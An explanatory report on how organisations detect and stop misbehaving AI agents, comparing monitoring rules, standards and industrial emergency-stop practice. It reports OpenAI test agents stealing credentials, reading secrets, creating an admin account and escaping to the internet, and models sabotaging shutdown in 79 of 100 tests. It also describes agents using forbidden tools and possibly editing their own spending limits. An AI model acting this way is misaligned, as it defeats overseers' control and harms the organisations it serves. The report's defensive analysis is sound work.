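*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out OpenAI's rule for its own research. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

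This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, because a run now continues after a severe alert only if staff can show the alert is wrong. The monitoring covers training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. For a newer model, Astra, it covers all use that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

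The rule depends on people responding to the alert. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes plans to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responds within a short time. In September the company told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown, and The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The monitor's false alarms would then be more disruptive, since nobody would check them first.

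The incident report's timeline gives some idea of what the rule might have changed. On 19 July a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had stolen login tokens and used them to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account on an internal server. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, and deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning. If the alert had started a 30-minute clock, the pause would have come at 12:33, about two hours before agents read the secrets.

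It would still have come eight days too late to prevent the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated afterwards that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The company also had earlier chances to intervene. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. On 5 July, responders recovering a server that agents had knocked out found unusual activity and opened a security incident. They rebuilt the server, but within two days agents were using it to reach the internet again.

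### What each minute costs

A business can make a rough estimate of what such delays cost:

loss = wrong actions per minute × harm per action × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to propagate + minutes until remaining access expires)

Propagating a stop means delivering the command to every system that must obey it. Suppose a fault makes a large retailer's agent issue 20 wrong refunds a minute at $40 each, a loss of $800 a minute. An alarm goes off after five minutes, and a manager takes ten more to decide to stop the agent. The command reaches the payment system almost at once, but a sub-agent keeps issuing refunds at the same rate for another 15 minutes because its login token is still valid.

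| Stage | Minutes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 5 | $4,000 |
| Decide to stop | 10 | $8,000 |
| Propagate the command | 0 | $0 |
| Wait for remaining access to expire | 15 | $12,000 |
| Total | 30 | $24,000 |

Half the loss occurs after the manager presses the button. If the payment system checked the agent's authority at each request, the loss would fall to $12,000. A faster command would save nothing here, although TechTarget's requirement that a stop take effect within fractions of a second would rule out the 15-minute token. If the manager took the full 30 minutes OpenAI allows its staff, the loss would rise to $40,000. That allowance may be reasonable for a research laboratory investigating a complicated alert, but it is a long time for a shop paying out $800 a minute.

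An automatic circuit breaker would limit the loss to $800 if it could detect the surge, trigger a stop and cut off all remaining access within one minute. A breaker at the gateway could do this if every refund passes through the gateway, because it could refuse the sub-agent's requests even while the token was valid.

The formula assumes that someone eventually detects the fault. If the agent issued one wrong refund an hour among thousands of good ones and nobody noticed for 90 days, the shop would lose $86,400, more than three times the loss from the fast fault. A breaker that counts refunds per minute would not trip. A weekly check of a sample of refunds against warehouse records would probably help more than a faster switch.

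The formula is also of little use for a single irreversible act. If an agent emails the customer database to a stranger, the loss is the same whether the shop stops the agent a second or an hour later. Only a check before the action can help, such as a fixed prohibition or a person's approval. *AgentBouncer* compared several defences and found that one which reacted after the event intervened too late.

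Harm may also grow faster over time. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used the access they had already gained to obtain more, so each hour of delay was probably worse than the one before. The formula may overstate the shop's loss, because it counts all the refunds as lost and the shop may recover some of them. It also leaves out the harm of stopping an agent that was working properly, so it isn't enough on its own to decide how sensitive a trigger should be.

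### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. That objection applies to the retailer. Detecting and deciding account for half its loss, and both would take longer if it ran 50 agents and could not tell which one was paying. OpenAI had this problem on 19 July, when the alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts and staff only later connected it to a particular set of test runs.

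His objection is a good reason to spend money on detection, but the design of a switch can make identification easier. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises businesses to list all their agents and give each one's workload its own identity. A record of a suspicious payment then shows which agent made it. OpenAI is developing a tool that can halt test runs by workload, type of agent or type of evaluation, so responders can stop a suspect group before they know which agent is at fault. The shop could similarly quarantine refunds from all its agents for ten minutes while someone reads the logs.

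### Steering before stopping

The security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort, according to the Finnish technology publication ETN. It says a business should stop a hijacked agent automatically and at once, because people cannot react fast enough. Much more often, in Check Point's view, an agent pursues its task too aggressively and uses a forbidden tool or deletes files when it meets an obstacle. Stopping the agent in such cases would also end its useful work, and staff may start to bypass a safeguard that interrupts them too often. Check Point would rather block the dangerous step and offer the agent a safe alternative, which it calls steering.

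In Check Point's experiment, offering agents an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did with no safeguard. ETN notes that this was research, not a performance test of a commercial product. The result, as ETN describes it, is about attacks, whereas Check Point's main argument is about agents that overreach without an attacker. Check Point also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

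*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks where an agent's data goes and, when the agent breaks a rule, sends it feedback on how to proceed safely. On one benchmark, agents completed more tasks with this system than with no defence, and no attack succeeded. The guardrails tested in *AgentGuard* (2026) made a coding agent safer in 129 of 300 runs, but in 55 runs the agent left harmless work undone, often because it gave up after a guardrail stepped in.

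Blocking an agent without an explanation may also make it take greater risks. Airlock Digital, which sells a steering product, makes this argument in Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026), and OpenAI's investigation gives it some support. OpenAI found that its models turned to forbidden methods more often the longer they worked on a task. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board.

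The same finding suggests that steering stops working when a task has no permitted solution, because there may be no safe alternative to offer and the agent will keep looking for a forbidden one. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a way to combine the two approaches. Its guardrail returns a faulty tool call with an explanation and lets the agent try again a set number of times. After that, it permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history. For the refund agent, the shop might allow two corrections on a refund under $40 and none on an attempt to change a customer's bank details.

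### Drills

Many organisations do not know their own figures for the formula. ISACA (2026), an association for audit and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in these fields, and 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% have a documented shutdown process that they test regularly. Among European respondents, 21% believed they could stop a system within half an hour. These are respondents' own estimates, and a drill might produce worse figures.

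To measure detection time, the shop could set up a copy of the refund agent that pays only test accounts, make it issue wrong refunds at a known rate, and record the time from the first wrong refund to the first alert. Staff should repeat the test at a much lower rate, because a fault that triggers an alert within a minute at 20 wrong refunds a minute may trigger none at one an hour.

Decision time is the time from the alert to the order to stop. The shop should measure it with unannounced drills, at least one of them at three in the morning. If the owner does not answer, the drill will show whether anyone else knows they have the authority to act.

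To measure propagation, staff record when each system starts refusing the agent. They should check the payment system's own records, because a control plane message saying the stop succeeded is weak evidence. OpenAI similarly warns its customers that a field marked "paused" in its alerts does not confirm that the agent has stopped. Staff then keep trying every old key and token until the last one fails, to measure how long remaining access lasts. The total paid to the test accounts should roughly match the formula. If it is higher, a process that nobody had counted was still making payments.

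The shop should also run the drill to check for false alarms, by sending the agent a morning's worth of valid refund requests from a simulated kettle recall. If the breaker trips, either the limit is too low or the person who announces recalls needs a way to raise it in advance.

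## Why the existing rules and frameworks do not add up to a design standard

A shop that ran all these drills would know how quickly it can stop its refund agent, but it would struggle to find an agreed figure to compare with its own. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again. Perez, a law professor, reads these texts for the powers and duties they create, but an engineer who reads them for instructions on what to build finds much the same gaps.

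### The texts against the six questions

Most of the texts describe a trigger only in general terms. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the list of outcomes in its AI Risk Management Framework, expects organisations to be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results are "inconsistent with intended use". NIST's explanatory note, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, says that such results do not always increase risk. For example, a refund agent that answers a question about cooking is operating outside its intended use but does no harm. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, says NIST also suggests applying metrics to the decision to deactivate a system. Each organisation has to find its own metrics, and NIST lets it adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as it likes.

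The most specific triggers come from the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2026 as an extension of NIST's framework. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile calls for an automatic shutdown when an agent reaches systems or data outside its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold. The operator still has to set that threshold. According to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), the profile also recommends defining several tiers of risk below the level that the organisation considers intolerable.

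The texts give better guidance on who may order a stop, mainly by telling each organisation to decide. The Secure Controls Framework's entry on kill switches gives the power to "authorized users or operators". A companion entry, myctrl.tools' *AAT-15.2—Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies*, has the organisation define both the criteria for deactivating an AI system and the people responsible. That entry carries a weight of 10 and the kill switch a weight of 4, which suggests that the catalogue gives settling responsibility a higher priority than having the switch. A general standard can hardly specify a role such as head of customer service, so leaving the choice to the shop seems reasonable. The texts leave open the harder case, in which the shop, its software vendor and the model provider can each stop part of the same agent.

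ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually cited as TS 8200, comes from the two main international standards organisations and is the closest of these documents to an engineering text. But it deliberately "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". It treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI's work and an external one that controls it, much like the control plane that TechTarget recommends. It also defines terms for what a stop cuts off. A control point is any part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, and a span of control is the set of points available for a given purpose. The shop could use these terms to record that the warehouse clerk's span covers the refund queue and the security team's span also covers the credentials.

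Other texts are less specific about what to cut off. The EU's AI Act refers to interrupting "the system", which for the refund agent could mean the harness, the model or the payment tool. The Berkeley profile allows a partial or complete shutdown, depending on severity. OWASP (2025), a non-profit, lists cascading failures and rogue agents among its ten leading risks. According to SC Media, its advice on reducing them includes "rapid" kill switches that can revoke compromised tools or agent connections.

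The texts typically describe speed with words like "rapid" instead of setting a time limit. The Secure Controls Framework uses "immediately". The controllability specification's ideal is to hand over control "within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". NIST includes response times among its safety metrics but sets no maximum, so an organization that takes 45 minutes to stop its agent can satisfy the framework as fully as one that takes two seconds, provided the risk is within the organization's own tolerance.

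Two texts fit together well on the state in which a stop should leave a system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online copy of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state, but ISO/IEC defines one as a state that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control", and adds that uncertain states count as unsafe. This definition is demanding, because a hard stop that leaves the shop unsure whether a $40 refund went through also leaves the system in an unsafe state until someone compares the shop's records with the payment company's. The 200 bad refunds scheduled for midnight would also make the state unsafe, even with every agent process stopped.

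The controllability specification is also the strongest on testing, with clauses on verification and validation, including functional tests, and annexes showing sample paperwork from them. NIST expects an organisation to demonstrate that a system can "fail safely" but does not prescribe how. The Berkeley profile recommends testing agents under partial system failures and resource shortages, which would test some of the same mechanisms as a shutdown drill.

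ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 have less to do with kill switches. NIST's comparison with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 matches NIST's own outcomes to clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. The process in those clauses may lead a company to conclude that it needs a kill switch. The Cybersecurity Framework covers a company's security in general, from governance to recovery after an incident, and applies to laptops as well as agents. Private companies can generally choose whether to follow it, although TechTarget describes it as a set of requirements that organisations must meet.

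In the table, a dash marks a question on which the text, or the published account of it, sets no requirement.

| Text | Trigger | Who may order it | What it cuts off | Speed | State left | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer's judgement | People assigned to oversight | "The system" | — | "Safe state", undefined | — |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to the company's risk process | Left to the company | — | — | — | — |
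| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Conditions the designer sets | Any authorised controller | Chosen control points | "Reasonable" | Safe state, defined | Verification and validation clauses |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Results "inconsistent with intended use" | Whoever the organisation assigns | The AI system | Measured, with no maximum | System can "fail safely" | Regular evaluation, method open |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Left to the company's incident plan | Left to the company | — | — | — | — |
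| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Names the risks | — | Tools or agent connections | "Rapid" | — | — |
| Secure Controls Framework, AAT-29.13 | "Unexpected behavior or harm" | "Authorized users or operators" | The agent's activity | "Immediately" | — | — |
| Berkeley profile | Breach of scope or risk threshold | Automatic rules, with people as a last resort | Part or all of the system | — | Investigation before restart | Agent under partial failure |

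A company could assemble a respectable outline of a standard from the best entry in each column, taking its triggers from Berkeley, its safe state and tests from the controllability specification, and its rule on authority from the Secure Controls Framework. But two companies could follow that outline and build switches that perform quite differently, and both could tell an auditor that they halt agents promptly. Suppose the first ends the agent's process in one second but leaves a payment token valid for another 15 minutes, while the second takes five minutes to stop the process and cancel every token. If a sub-agent keeps using whatever access remains, and losses run at the large retailer's $800 a minute, the first company loses about $12,000 after the stop order and the second loses $4,000.

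### The European duty that does not yet apply

The EU's AI Act requires companies to have a means of halting high-risk systems safely, but nobody has to comply with that rule yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. In its launch statement, carried by Help Net Security, JetStream claims that the Act "now requires" companies to have such a means. That may never be true of many of the agents that its customers run, because a refund agent, for example, probably falls into neither group.

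Once the rule applies, it will still leave much of the engineering open. The supplier of a high-risk system must deliver it in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it stop it, "as appropriate and proportionate". Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". That list does not include the system's value to the business, which TechTarget treats as a guide to how sophisticated the switch should be. Perez points to a separate article that requires a company using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is "reason to consider" that it presents a risk. In his reading, the Act does not specify who may order the suspension, what evidence is needed or when the system may resume. European standards bodies are still drafting documents that could supply some of the detail.

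### A stop rule in a file that the agent reads

KILLSWITCH.md's *AI Agent Emergency Stop Protocol* (2026) does include numbers. It describes a plain-text file that developers put in the main folder of a software project, next to the file that tells an agent how to work there. The site calls this an "Open Standard" at the top of the page and, further down, "an open specification" that anyone may use under a free licence. The site's web address is for sale under the slogan "Own the standard", and the site names no standards body that has approved the text.

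| Field | Settings in the published example |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Spending of $50, or $200 in a day; 100,000 tokens a minute; an error rate of 25%; five failures in a row |
| Forbidden | Files that hold passwords or keys; overwriting shared code, deleting a database, sending bulk email |
| Escalation | Slow down, then pause and notify someone, then stop fully and save the state |
| Audit | A log that software can add to but not rewrite |
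| Override | Human approval |

These are sensible things to write down, and they let a reviewer see quickly what the developers intended. But according to the site, the agent "reads it on startup", so the limits are only as reliable as any other typed instruction. If someone lowers the spending limit at noon, an agent that started at nine may still follow the old one. The agent also may not have a record of how much it has spent, since the provider's billing system keeps that count.

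A coding agent poses a further problem because its job is to edit files in the folder that holds this file. It could change the $50 limit to $500 while tidying up the project's settings, without intending to escape control. The published full stop also saves the agent's state but doesn't cancel its credentials. The instruction to cancel them is in a separate file from the same family, TERMINATE.md, which a developer might not have installed.

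Perez reviews theoretical work that gives a more general reason to distrust a rule of this kind. Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent someone from pressing their shutdown button, or in some cases to cause it to be pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues proved that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for finishing the task. A designer would instead have to rank the stop command above every other goal. These proofs concern idealised agents that pursue well-defined goals, whereas a language model that overspends may simply have lost track. Perez concludes that the controls have to sit outside the agent, and this holds in both cases.

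KILLSWITCH.md could still be useful if something other than the agent enforced it. According to its site, ordinary code can parse the settings, so a control plane could read a copy that the agent cannot edit, take the spending figures from the provider's bill and have the gateway block the forbidden actions. Different companies' tools could then share the file as a common format for recording limits. The site's regulatory claims need updating first, because the page, last revised in March 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the date European shutdown requirements take effect.

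### The Stanford critique of the Berkeley profile

The Berkeley profile keeps the stop outside the agent and treats the agent as untrusted. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a commentary on the profile, calls it the most comprehensive public framework for managing agents' risks but argues that its controls would fail against the agents it describes.

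The commentary first addresses human review. The profile recommends a checkpoint after the agent has worked unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls to other software. An agent can search for information, fetch data and hand part of the job to another agent before it reaches either limit, so the reviewer may see the important decisions only afterwards. The commentary instead proposes that a person approve specified sensitive actions before the agent carries them out.

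This is right for refunds, since a review after every 50 calls could follow 49 bad payments. But the commentary's claim that agents do not work in discrete steps goes too far, because each refund request leaves the harness as a separate message, and the gateway can hold any of them for approval. The profile also includes some controls that act in advance. PPC Land reports that it calls for human approval of external communications and checks on an agent's plan before execution.

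The objection about resistance is stronger. The profile cites evidence that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests, and it tells organisations to prevent agents from getting round a shutdown. Stanford Law School complains that the profile does not explain how a shutdown mechanism would survive an agent that resists it. An engineer would also want a method, such as a rule that no credential the agent holds may give access to the control plane.

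The commentary also argues that the profile treats a shutdown as the end of one program, when an agent may already have delegated tasks and passed on keys: "Killing the parent does not recall the children". It proposes instead a kill switch that records the agent's state, along with rollback, quarantine, limits on how much an agent may do or spend, and controls on messages between agents. This is good advice, but the profile does include partial shutdowns and an investigation before restart, which suggests that its designers had more than a single event in mind.

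The commentary recommends its author's own catalogue of 48 controls as the remedy. It describes the catalogue's kill switch as providing an "immediate stop capability" but gives no time limit or test, so a builder has to guess what is required, much as with the Secure Controls Framework.

### Why one design would not fit

Developers build and control agents in different ways. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 9 of 35 participants described restricting the data or tools that their agents could reach, and 5 had built agents that could reflect on their work and try again. One participant's team had given up on a fully adaptable agent and used a predefined workflow instead. Such a workflow can stop before its next step. An agent that retries after failures may treat a blocked request as another error to work around, so it needs a stop that does more than refuse the request.

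These differences make a single design unlikely, but a standard could still require the same result from every design. For example, it could require protected systems to stop accepting new requests from the agent within a set time after a stop order. A tester could check this at the payment system without knowing how the agent works. Makers of industrial machines already follow common rules for emergency stops, even for machines as different as presses and conveyors.

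Divided control is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, describes several arrangements. An operator may run the agent itself and rent only the model, or a provider may run the whole agent. In a hybrid arrangement, a remote harness directs tools inside the operator's own network, so each company runs part of the same task. The company that can stop the task may then be unable to cancel the task's token.

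When stopping an agent depends on several companies, no single company can promise the result, which makes both a common requirement and a common design harder to write. If the payment company accepts a token for 15 minutes, the agent's vendor cannot guarantee that refunds will end within 30 seconds. A standard could divide the time, allowing perhaps five seconds for the harness and 25 for the payment company, but companies with no contract between them would then have to accept each other's figures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes responsibility as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. It draws on a report that lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents.

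Perez takes such divisions as evidence that stopping AI is fundamentally a legal and institutional problem, but his data on agents support this less clearly. He had language models from two laboratories independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, cases such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked the legal authority to act, while cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means. This suggests that clearer legal authority would not be enough to stop many of the agents in his sample. The finding is tentative, because reported incidents are not a random sample and a language model may misjudge what could have stopped a system.

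The safe state also varies with the task. The refund agent can stop where it is if someone reconciles the payments, but the agent in the cold store needs a thermostat to take over, so no standard could prescribe one end state for both. A standard could, however, require each operator to define the safe state in advance and demonstrate that stopping the agent leads to it. The ISO/IEC definition is general enough for either agent.

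Commercial secrecy only partly explains the lack of a design standard. CrowdStrike, MuleSoft and JetStream have reasons to build different products and keep some of the workings private, which may be why buyers find their switches hard to compare. But a tester can measure how long an old key keeps working without seeing the code, and KILLSWITCH.md has not become a standard even though anyone can copy it for free.

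### Why there are no common performance requirements

The lack of an agreed test helps explain why numerical limits are missing, since a 30-second limit means little until vendors agree when the clock starts. It has little bearing on the variety of designs. Agreeing on a test is difficult partly for scientific reasons. According to PPC Land's summary, the Berkeley profile describes many techniques for measuring agents' risks as underdeveloped and notes that models have shown they can recognise tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could distort a measurement of how quickly a monitor catches misbehaviour.

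That problem hardly affects the mechanical half of a stop. The payment system accepts or rejects a cancelled key regardless of what the model suspects about the drill. Once testers have settled the starting point, they mostly need to agree on which systems must reject the agent's requests before it counts as stopped.

The other reason the numbers are missing is that the technology is new. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which maps risks to published frameworks for use in audits, finds that the frameworks it could match to agents all appeared in 2025 and 2026, and that coverage elsewhere is thin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the governance of agents as only beginning to emerge. NIST is revising its AI framework. The controllability document is a "technical specification", a label ISO uses for subjects that are still under development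 and on which it expects agreement on a full international standard only later.

Detection tools are new and their error rates vary widely, which is a good explanation for the lack of figures on detection. Newness is a weaker explanation for the lack of figures on the other steps in stopping an agent, because companies were cancelling credentials and capping transactions long before they had AI agents, and they know how to time both. A standard could set limits for revocation now and leave detection to a later edition.

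## How machinery and electronic trading standardised the emergency stop

Printing presses, bottling lines and welding robots are mechanically very different, but their makers build emergency stops to the same published rules. Stockbrokers whose trading systems share no software also have to meet common rules. The rules in both fields have had to require the same result from very different equipment, which is a problem the AI frameworks have not solved.

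### A button that always works

The main standard for machines is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery*. The third edition, from October 2015, is still current, although ISO is reviewing it. It covers the emergency stop whatever type of energy the machine uses, so the same requirements apply to an electric saw and a hydraulic press.

A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. After someone presses the button, start commands must have no effect until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. For the refund agent, this would mean that issuing a new credential does not by itself relaunch it.

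Some equipment has to keep working during an emergency stop. The stop must not interfere with fire suppression or the release of trapped people, and ISO notes that a magnetic chuck, which grips a metal workpiece, may need to stay on. If the chuck lost power, a spinning workpiece could fly off.

ISO 13850 also requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to think through the consequences before pressing the button. The designer has to consider them in advance and make sure that stopping creates no new hazard. A warehouse clerk who suspects an AI agent is issuing bad refunds may hesitate to stop it if doing so could leave hundreds of payments in an unknown state.

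The standard does not allow an emergency stop to replace other safeguards. A builder must still guard a blade that has a stop button nearby, and by the same reasoning an operator would still need to set a refund limit for an agent that has a kill switch. The standard exempts hand-held machines and any machine on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. If a standard for a particular kind of machine has different provisions, those take precedence, so the general rules do not have to cover every case.

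### Three ways to stop a machine

A machine's stop category determines how it comes to rest. Builders take the three categories from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes how one manufacturer applies them.

A category 0 stop removes power from the moving parts immediately. It would suit a slow conveyor belt that friction halts almost at once.

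A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for the IRC5 robot controller, describes a stop in which the motors bring the robot to rest and the controller then removes their power after about one second. Without that braking, a heavy arm might keep swinging under its own momentum.

A category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on. A robot could use it to hold a part in place while someone changes the robot's operating mode. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, builders may not use category 2 to shut down a machine in a dangerous situation. A motor manual from JVL, which restates the standard, limits emergency stops to categories 0 and 1 and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. The US electrical standard for industrial machinery, NFPA 79, defines the categories the same way,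 according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

An operator could describe agent stops in similar terms. A hard stop resembles category 0, and letting the agent finish its current refund before revoking its credentials resembles category 1. A quarantine that leaves the credentials valid is closest to category 2, so under the machine builders' rule it would not count as an emergency stop.

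### How reliable the stop has to be

A stop function can fail, and ISO 13849-1 gives builders a method for deciding how unlikely that failure has to be. The current edition (ISO, 2023) applies to the parts of a control system that perform safety functions, whatever technology they use. BSI's *Reducing the health and safety risks of machinery* lists packaging machines, printing machines and presses among the equipment it covers.

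The method uses a risk graph, a small decision tree. As Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* explains, the builder assesses how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. Each question has two answers, and the answers together determine the required performance level, from a to e. At level a, the control system must average less than one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, and at level e, less than one per 10 million hours.

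| Possible injury | Exposure | Can the person avoid it? | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom | Yes, in some conditions | a |
| Slight | Seldom | Scarcely | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Yes, in some conditions | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Scarcely | c |
| Serious | Seldom | Yes, in some conditions | c |
| Serious | Seldom | Scarcely | d |
| Serious | Frequent | Yes, in some conditions | d |
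| Serious | Frequent | Scarcely | e |

For example, a worker may place metal sheets by hand into a press that shapes them. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams in front of the opening, stops the press when a hand breaks a beam. If the light curtain failed, the press could crush the worker's hand, which is a serious injury. Exposure is frequent because the worker reaches in several times a minute, and the press closes too quickly for the worker to pull away. The light curtain and the controls behind it therefore need level e.

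The builder can lower the requirement by changing the machine. If the press closed slowly enough for the worker to withdraw in time, the required level would fall to d. If a robot also loaded the sheets and the worker reached in only once a week to clear a jam, it would fall to c. These judgements leave some room for argument, which the latest revision is meant to reduce. Pilz's *Important functional safety standard re-drafted* (2023) reports that the revision uses five factors, including how fast the hazard develops and whether the person can escape, to assess whether someone can avoid a hazard.

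The required level does not depend on the press's commercial value. A press that stamps $1 brackets and one that stamps $5,000 aircraft parts need the same level if they put a worker's hand at the same risk. TechTarget, by contrast, recommends that businesses consider an agent's value when they choose a kill switch. ISO 13850 does take some of the owner's losses into account, since it defines an emergency stop as protecting machinery and work in progress as well as people, but those are losses that a stop can prevent, not a measure of how much the machine earns.

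The standard leaves others to set the level for particular applications. Builders determine it separately for each safety function, so the light curtain and the emergency-stop button on one press may need different levels. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, explains in *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) that each function's specification must include the triggering event, the reaction that leads to the intended safe state, and the required level. A shop could write the same details for its refund agent on one page.

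The 2023 edition also has a clause on reducing people's motivation to defeat safety functions, according to ISO's contents list. Check Point similarly worries that staff will bypass safeguards on agents if they interrupt work too often.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the problem to a software update that reached only seven of eight servers.

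Knight had written new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The eighth server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a setting that activated it. The old code split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when they added up to the full amount. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the old code, so it now kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

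In about 45 minutes, the malfunction turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails about an error in the old code, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not linked to any control that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not show it.

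The firm also had no procedure for halting the system that sent the orders, so its engineers looked for the fault while trading continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to run the old code as well, which made the problem worse.

Detecting the problem therefore took less time than deciding what to do about it. Knight needed a way to disconnect the system before anyone understood the fault, and staff who knew they were allowed to use it. The failed repair also shows why a shop should stop its refund agent before restoring an earlier version, which may have a fault of its own.

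### What a broker must block

Knight broke an existing SEC rule, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the program could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

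No person could keep up with that, so the rule requires automatic checks before an order goes to the market. The broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must count each order when it sends it, whether or not it leads to a trade. If the shop applied that principle to its refund agent, the 200 refunds due at midnight would count against the limit at five o'clock, when the agent schedules them.

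The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* generally requires a broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", although it can assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker. The rule requires a review at least once a year and an annual certificate from the chief executive, but does not mention a kill switch. The SEC describes the financial controls as a "uniform baseline standard", but expects brokers that serve small investors to build different controls from those that serve high-speed traders.

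A firm with that flexibility can misjudge its own controls, as Knight's reviews showed. Its staff had compared the controls with the rule and concluded that they complied, but according to the SEC they had not considered what would happen if the order-sending system malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. A rule that lets companies design their own controls therefore needs a demanding test as well as a review.

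### What a European trading firm must be able to cancel

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which it calls "kill functionality". The current version dates from 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

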